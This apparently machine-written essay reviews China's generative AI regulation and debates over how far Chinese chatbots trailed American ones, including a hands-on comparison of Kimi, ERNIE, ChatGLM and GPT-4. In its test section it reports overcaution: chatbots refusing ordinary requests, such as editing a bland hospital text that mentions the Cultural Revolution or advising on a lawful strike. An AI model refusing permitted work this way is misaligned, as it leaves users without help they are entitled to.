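Small companies that could not afford to train a model had to pay for an approved closed model, use an open one such as Baichuan-13B unchanged, or fine-tune an open one and explain the process to regulators. Most would also have to buy a content filter from a giant such as Baidu or Tencent, so the rules probably brought some income to their largest competitors. Large companies faced risks too. Shares in the speech-technology company iFlytek fell 10% after its study tablet produced content calling Mao Zedong “narrow-minded” and “intolerant”.

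### The Hugging Face block

Hugging Face, a New York company, hosts AI models and datasets online for anyone to download, including more than 200,000 open-source models in 2023. By 12 September that year, people in mainland China could not reach the site without a VPN. A Beijing engineer who called himself Johnson7788 ran network tests, contacted the company and concluded that the CAC had blocked the site. He then spent weeks calling and emailing government offices, which kept referring him to one another.

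The authorities' reason was unclear. L-Squared thought the site had probably broken the new rules by giving people access to non-compliant models. She suggested that officials might also want developers to use Chinese platforms. The Chinese platforms were much smaller. Alibaba's ModelScope had just over 1,000 models, and a search for Meta's open-source model Llama on the code-sharing site Gitee gave about 200 results, compared with over 9,000 on Hugging Face.

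Johnson told the authorities that training models had become almost impossible, but he was pleading for the site's return, and L-Squared's own account was more moderate. Businesses and universities usually had legal ways to use a VPN, so the teams training China's largest models could probably still get what they needed. The block mainly hurt independent programmers and beginners. That could mean fewer skilled engineers in later years, but it would hardly explain a weak Chinese model in 2023.

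### “AI in Chains”

The researcher Ciel Qi took L-Squared's criticism further in ChinaTalk's *AI in Chains*, giving three reasons why the rules might stall Chinese generative AI.

Her first argument was that censorship would narrow the training data and so make models worse. The draft security requirements would have made developers blacklist any source in which more than 5% of the content was illegal or harmful, and Chinese officials define harmful content broadly. A model trained this way would probably know less about politics and recent history, but it is less clear that it would be worse at mathematics or programming, since censors have little reason to remove textbooks and code.

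Qi also argued that the rules would overburden providers. Besides registering, providers had to assess their data and train, evaluate and certify the people who labelled it. Chinese companies commonly outsourced this work, so they would have to pay for new in-house work. Staff who prepared documents for regulators had less time to fix bugs and improve the product. This fits what L-Squared had heard from companies.

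Finally, Qi expected users to avoid Chinese chatbots because they might accidentally generate something illegal, and providers had to report illegal use to the authorities. Users might turn to foreign chatbots instead, and Chinese companies would lose revenue and feedback. This is her least convincing argument, because using ChatGPT through a VPN was also legally risky and ERNIE Bot already had tens of millions of users.

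Qi conceded that the slowdown was “not inevitable”. The government had called the measures interim and might amend them, and the security requirements could become milder before they were final.

### Slower progress or only higher costs?

L-Squared and Qi made a good case that the rules made companies spend time and money, but they did not show that Chinese models improved more slowly as a result. L-Squared admitted she could not tell how much of the gap with GPT-4 came from compliance and how much from other causes, such as a lack of talent.

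The rules could still have affected quality. If Baidu kept ERNIE Bot behind a waiting list for five months because it needed approval, it lost months of the user feedback that Li was counting on. But Baidu could keep training the model in the meantime, and ChinaTalk had no measure of how much the lost feedback mattered.

A direct test would compare a model's performance on nonpolitical tasks before and after its developer prepared it for the censors. A drop in its programming score would be good evidence for Welch and Schneider's argument. None of these ChinaTalk posts reported such a test. The funny or evasive answers they did report show that a chatbot was less helpful on sensitive subjects, a real but narrower fault.

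Drawing on the work of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, L-Squared argued that a country's technological strength depends partly on how widely its businesses use new inventions. The rules could limit that use even if China's models were excellent, because a shop or clinic may give up on a chatbot over the paperwork. But the exemption for internal tools weakened this effect. An investor told her that many Chinese companies, large and small, were using the exemption to build bots for their own staff from open-source models.

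### How the CAC enforced the rules

By 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, eleven companies had reportedly received approval to open their services to the public.

It was less clear what approval involved. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many firms only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, but Sheehan thought regulators were running something closer to a licensing system, because they withheld registration until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise tried to settle the question in ChinaTalk's 2024 study of the registry, *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by reading official documents and interviewing several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process.

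Bit Wise found that companies now faced two procedures. The original algorithm registration, introduced in 2022, was largely a formality in which a company filed its details within ten working days after launching a service. For generative AI products open to the public, officials had added a second procedure that the Interim Measures did not spell out. Before release, the company gave the provincial office test accounts so that officials, or possibly outside contractors, could try the model. If they disliked its answers, the company had to fine-tune it and submit it again, sometimes several times. Everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected political content to be the main concern.

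For a public chatbot, registration was in effect a licence, so Sheehan's description was the better one. Bit Wise warned that the sources sometimes contradicted each other and that procedures kept changing. Some industry insiders also said officials had included products meant only for businesses, which is stronger evidence for L-Squared's reading than her list of algorithms.

By August 2024, 190 models had completed the process. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr had estimated in May that China had 305 models and that about 45% of them were registered. The rest had not necessarily failed, since academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to release them. The CAC does not publish unsuccessful applications, and a company can't formally fail, because it can keep adjusting its model and trying again. The number of models that keep being revised and resubmitted is therefore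 unknown.

ChinaTalk later published a much larger count in Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, which analysed more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025. The records included deep synthesis algorithms as well as generative AI services, and one company could have many entries, so the total is not a count of models. Review typically took two to five months.

Upgrades proved less of an obstacle than L-Squared had feared. Few developers filed their updates, and the startup DeepSeek had a single registry entry for its model family, including V3 and R1. Developers could therefore release new versions without waiting months for each one to be listed. The CAC may still have checked these versions informally, since Bit Wise reported that officials stayed in contact with companies after a launch.

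Some local governments paid companies to register. Dozens of cities offered 500,000 to 5 million RMB for each filing. The smallest reward was five times the largest fine in the Draft Measures. In Shanghai, Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million RMB between 2023 and 2025. These payments must have offset some of the compliance costs, at least in richer cities. They also make the number of filings a poor measure of innovation, as Qian pointed out, because some companies may have filed mainly for the money.

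The Interim Measures still applied in late 2026. By 31 October, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing process, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). That was more than six times as many as in August 2024. Another 955 apps and functions had registered with local offices, a separate procedure for products that use a model already on file. Registration helps the small businesses L-Squared worried about, because they do not have to put a model of their own through the tests. But they may still have to wait, as Qian put the usual review time for such products at two to three months.

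China still had no comprehensive AI law, although observers had expected one in 2024. Caixin reported in November 2026 that the government would speed up work on one. Meanwhile, regulators kept adding rules for particular products. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists rules that were introduced or took effect in 2026 on AI agents, human-like companions, deep synthesis and labels for AI-made content.

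The CAC may take down services that operate without the filing, especially those that have many users or generate illegal content, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). App stores must check that a service complies before they list it, and companion services with a million registered users need a security assessment. The founder of one companion service, Alien Chat, was facing criminal prosecution over pornographic content its AI generated.

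## Were Chinese models years or months behind?

In 2023, estimates of how far Chinese models trailed American ones ranged from several months to four years. The people making them had different evidence and meant different things by “behind”.

### The case for “years”

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned the US Senate that regulation could slow American companies down and let China move faster. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board, disagreed the next month in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), a *Foreign Affairs* article she wrote with the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao. They argued that China trailed its competitors in LLMs by “years, not months”, so Congress could regulate AI without handing China the lead.

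Toner and her co-authors had heard from Chinese researchers that China's LLMs were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. They compared Chinese teams, which relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting research published abroad, to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would probably slow down if the leaders did. They also thought outsiders were too easily impressed. WuDao 2.0, a 2021 release from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had won admiring headlines for having ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it combined several models, which inflated the count.

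In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, Ding and Xiao (2023) examined 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022 and found that some developers had run short of computing power. Huawei stopped training its PanGu-α model after using about a fifth of the computation used for GPT-3, although PanGu-α had more parameters. Alibaba planned to train its PLUG model for 120 days but cut this to 35. Only three of the 26 teams explicitly mentioned training without chips from Nvidia, the American market leader.

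But Ding and Xiao also judged in April that the top Chinese models were “not far behind” Western ones, which is hard to reconcile with “years, not months” in June. The likely explanation is that their review stopped in 2022, when GPT-3 was still the usual comparison. The Chinese company Inspur had used slightly more computation than GPT-3 for its Yuan 1.0 model in 2021. GPT-4 then used more than fifty times as much as Yuan 1.0, based on an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. A laboratory that had nearly caught up with GPT-3 could therefore be far behind when GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

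Other estimates from 2023 were more mixed. Some experts put the Chinese industry 18 months to three years behind ChatGPT, as Ben Jiang reported in *How quickly are China's ChatGPT-style services catching up with Microsoft-backed OpenAI?* iFlytek's chairman promised to surpass ChatGPT in Chinese by October. In *China-Made LLMs Lag Far Behind ChatGPT, Industry Sources Say* (Liu, 2023), Qiu Xipeng, who led Fudan University's Moss model, said Chinese models were similar to ChatGPT for conversation but would not match it as productivity tools for months. Yang Zhiming, an AI company founder, put them “one to two generations” behind. He thought time was a poor measure because OpenAI would keep speeding up.

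In November, Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, made the gloomiest forecast. He expected China to trail by two to four years “for a long time, if not forever”. Besides regulation and the Hugging Face block, he blamed the way people on the Chinese internet use puns and deliberate misspellings to get past censors, which can teach a model misleading links between words. This is a nuisance for developers, but it would matter less to a company that filtered its Chinese text well and also trained on English.

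### James Wang's explanation

On 29 September Schneider released his podcast interview with James Wang, a partner at the venture capital firm Creative Ventures, which sponsored the episode. Schneider asked why models like ERNIE lagged so far behind when the research papers were public.

In ChinaTalk's transcript, Wang said that ChatGPT was better than Google's chatbot Bard largely because OpenAI had tuned it by hand for common questions. A rival can't copy that work from a paper. He had heard that Chinese companies spent a lot of time and energy on compliance, though he called this speculation. He also thought many entrepreneurs there lacked the motivation to build world-leading models. Regulators had “stomped on” the technology industry before, and many founders were trying to leave the country.

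Schneider pointed out that Chinese firms could hire people with doctorates to rate answers, just as American firms did. Wang replied that being near the leaders mattered in a fast-moving field, because small delays add up over many rounds of experiments.

He also doubted that Chinese chips could easily replace Nvidia's. Most AI researchers relied on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and a company that switched would have to rebuild many of its tools. Even the American chipmaker AMD had produced only a buggy substitute.

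The point about CUDA was specific and has held up well. His claim about motivation was weaker, because Baichuan's founder, for example, was ambitious that spring.

### ChinaTalk's test

L-Squared and Zhang noticed that hardly anyone had checked the “years” claim by using the models. Between 2 and 15 November 2023, they tested Moonshot's Kimi, Baidu's ERNIE 4.0, and Zhipu and Tsinghua's ChatGLM2 against GPT-4. They left out Yi-34B, from Kai-Fu Lee's startup 01.AI, partly because consumers could not use it directly.

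The two editors chose five tasks that an office worker in China might give a bilingual chatbot: editing English, brainstorming and planning, summarising, writing in Chinese, and finding information online. Each task had two prompts, some with follow-up questions, and the editors judged the answers themselves.

Kimi's clearest advantage was its context window, the amount of text it could take in at once. It accepted about 200,000 Chinese characters, compared with 25,000 for GPT-4-32k, a version of GPT-4 made for long inputs. ChatGLM took 8,000 and ERNIE only 2,000, so the editors had to split an English passage of under 500 words into three pieces before ERNIE could edit it. Kimi did well at summarising a transcript of more than 9,000 English words and answering questions about the middle of it, where models often lose track. But GPT-4-32k could also have handled a transcript of that length,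 so this did not test Kimi's extra capacity.

All three Chinese models made things up. ERNIE described a podcast interview about Kenya as a comparison of the economies of North and South Tasmania. The transcript mentioned Kenya 34 times and Tasmania once. ChatGLM suggested blog topics on climate change but, when asked to outline the first, outlined an essay on AI in education. Kimi's mistakes were harder to spot. It wrote that the Bletchley Declaration stressed keeping AI under human control, which sounds right but isn't in the text.

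Kimi at least gave working links, so a user could check its answers, while none of ChatGLM's links worked. When asked for its sources, ERNIE explained how to use a search engine and suggested Google, which China blocks, before Baidu.

ChatGLM also refused requests most readily. It would not edit a bland introduction to a Beijing hospital until the editors removed a mention of the Cultural Revolution. It refused to summarise an article from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, but summarised the same article when they uploaded it as a PDF. Kimi and ChatGLM refused all four questions about Taiwan. ERNIE answered one by copying a government white paper, and GPT-4 answered all four.

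GPT-4's answers about China were not always frank either. When the editors asked in Chinese about workers' rights, GPT-4 relied on state media and government sources until they requested a more balanced answer. When they asked how to organise a strike over unpaid wages, ERNIE and GPT-4 gave similar practical advice, but Kimi responded that it was “not allowed” to make suggestions.

ChinaTalk's *GPT-4 vs China's Top LLM*, the second part of the comparison, found GPT-4 clearly ahead in editing English. GPT-4 cut the hospital text to about half its length but introduced a couple of errors. Only its version of a law school advertisement needed no further work. The editors saw little difference between GPT-4 and Kimi in brainstorming, summarising, Chinese writing and online research. GPT-4 wrote the better Tang-style poem, but it ended a Chinese business email with a literal translation of “most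 sincere regards”, where the Chinese models used the customary good wishes.

L-Squared and Zhang concluded that for typical office work the gap between Kimi and GPT-4 was “not that big”, which cast doubt on the claim that Chinese models were years behind. They called their method “far from rigorous” and said a larger test might show GPT-4's superiority more clearly. GPT-4 also worked with images and had far more plug-ins. Kimi had only just opened to the public.

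### How much ten prompts can show

Like Zhang's earlier test of ERNIE Bot, this one could reveal a large practical fault, such as ERNIE's 2,000-character limit. But ten prompts are not enough to rank two models that both do reasonably well, especially since the editors did not try variations of each prompt.

The tasks may also have been too easy to separate the models. All four wrote an email that a person could send, so that task was a poor test of whether one was much better than the others.

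The editors knew which model had written each answer, so their expectations could have affected their judgement. The exception was the poetry round, in which they invited readers to vote on four unlabelled poems. They also called their American model only "GPT-4", although OpenAI introduced GPT-4 Turbo during the two-week test.

The most serious omission was mathematics and programming. In January 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a broader evaluation in which Zhipu's GLM-4, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and ERNIE 4.0 scored just below GPT-4 Turbo overall. *China-Developed Large AI Models Are Still Weak in Complex Reasoning* (Liu, 2024) reported that they were close in language and knowledge but still needed much improvement in reasoning. ERNIE had matched GPT-4 Turbo on reasoning in the Hong Kong test, but largely on classic puzzles. On harder problems, OpenAI probably had a lead that ten office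 prompts could not detect.

### The 17-point gap

One of the editors' caveats relied on a probably mistaken claim that GPT-4 was 17 points ahead of Kimi on SuperCLUE, a Chinese leaderboard. Their own figures were 89 points for GPT-4 Turbo, 75 for GPT-4 and 71.12 for GPT-3.5.

The 17-point gap is almost certainly between Kimi and GPT-4 Turbo. That would give Kimi a score of 72, slightly better than GPT-3.5 and only about three points behind GPT-4. If the gap were with GPT-4, Kimi would have scored 58, far worse than GPT-3.5 and odd for a model near the top of the Chinese ranking. Kimi's small gap with GPT-4 supports the editors' conclusion about that model better than they realised, but OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4 Turbo, was well ahead of both.

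The leaderboard should be read with some caution. *SuperCLUE* (2023) describes its original design, in which GPT-4 marked the open-ended answers, with the same risk of favouritism as on AlignBench. L-Squared and Zhang distrusted the ranking because its methods were opaque and because it put ERNIE ahead of GPT-4 in one category. The second reason looks weaker now, since the graders in Hong Kong also preferred ERNIE on some Chinese tasks.

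By April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo led the best Chinese models on SuperCLUE by just over four points, Ding reported in *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models*, in his newsletter ChinAI. That edition had 2,194 questions and used four AI models as judges. Its organisers checked 100 of the judges' evaluations by hand and found about 94% agreement. The questions and judges had changed over the year, so the fall in the lead from 17 points to four is not an exact measure of progress.

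### What “behind” can mean

By release date, China was only months behind. Baidu unveiled ERNIE Bot three and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But release dates measure how quickly a company can launch something, so the comparison favors fast followers. In 2026, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with similar benchmark results, but in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 did not accept that this settled whether Chinese models had caught up.

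Benchmark scores are a better measure of quality, but they give the gap in points. Converting points to months requires knowing when an American model first reached the same score. In late 2023, ERNIE 3.5 scored about the same as GPT-3.5 on AlignBench's Chinese tasks, as did Kimi on SuperCLUE. ChatGPT had launched with a GPT-3.5 model a year earlier, so the gap in Chinese was roughly a year.

For an office worker who needed summaries, the gap could be close to zero, because a better model adds little once a summary is good enough to use. The gap would have been larger for an accountant. Lin Dahua of the Shanghai AI Laboratory warned that a chatbot that was weak at calculation could not be trusted with a company's financial statements.

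The case that Chinese models were years behind is strongest when it concerns inventing new methods. A company that copied every American advance within six months would stay six months behind on benchmarks and might never lead. Kimi's long context window suggests that a Chinese startup could already get ahead on one feature, but neither ChinaTalk's test nor a leaderboard could show who would invent the next important technique.

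Toner's group and ChinaTalk's editors were therefore partly discussing different things. But the estimate of two or three years was about the models themselves, and later evidence can test it.

### The gap in months

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. For every day since early 2023, it takes the best Chinese score and calculates how long ago the leading American model was last at or below that level. It treats scores within one point as equal. Up to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 came out in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4.

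If China had needed two or three years to match GPT-4, it would have done so between March 2025 and March 2026. The 2023 estimates were therefore too pessimistic as forecasts, but they may have been more accurate as descriptions of early 2023. Epoch's data begin in January 2023, so its method could not have detected a two-year gap at that time. Chinese models might have resembled American ones from 2020 or 2021 and then caught up quickly.

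Most newer estimates are smaller. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind American ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV reported. These were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That average is only a rough guide to the Chinese gap, though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight.

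A US government evaluation from May 2026 seems to have been less favourable, judging by the title of a forum thread about it, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. One commenter thought DeepSeek had tuned its model for public benchmarks, which would explain weaker results on unpublished tests. The commenter also offered a less charitable interpretation, that American models did best on tests only the US government could run.

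One of ChinaTalk's guests, evidently James Wang, changed his mind before most of these figures existed. More than a year after his 2023 interview, he commented under ChinaTalk's translated interview with DeepSeek's chief executive that he had expected China to lag “for a while”. The commenter quoted an answer from his own ChinaTalk appearance, and it matches Wang's word for word. He wrote that he “wasn't precisely wrong”, but that the rules had become clearer and the culture had changed, with DeepSeek hiring people who cared more about hard problems than money. He also noted that matching something already known to be possible is easier than doing it first.

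### Chips and borrowed answers

American export controls make all these figures harder to interpret. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A gap of a few months despite having so much less computing power could mean that Chinese engineers use their chips very efficiently and would catch up if they could buy more.

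But the chips are often American too. People in the industry told the Asia Society that Huawei's were about two generations behind. The society's account of a Chinese AI conference, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), says companies still train their best models largely on foreign hardware, which they access through partners abroad. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that the software for Chinese chips also remains buggy and poorly documented, much as Wang had warned. The measured gap therefore reflects Chinese companies' access to Nvidia's chips, and it could be much larger without them.

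Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, causes a similar problem. A Chinese company that distils an American model can raise its scores soon after the original comes out, without working out how to build the original. It would then look only months behind while still being in the slipstream that Toner and her co-authors described. Benchmarks can't show how much of a model's ability came from distillation, because they give the same score whether a skill was copied or developed independently.
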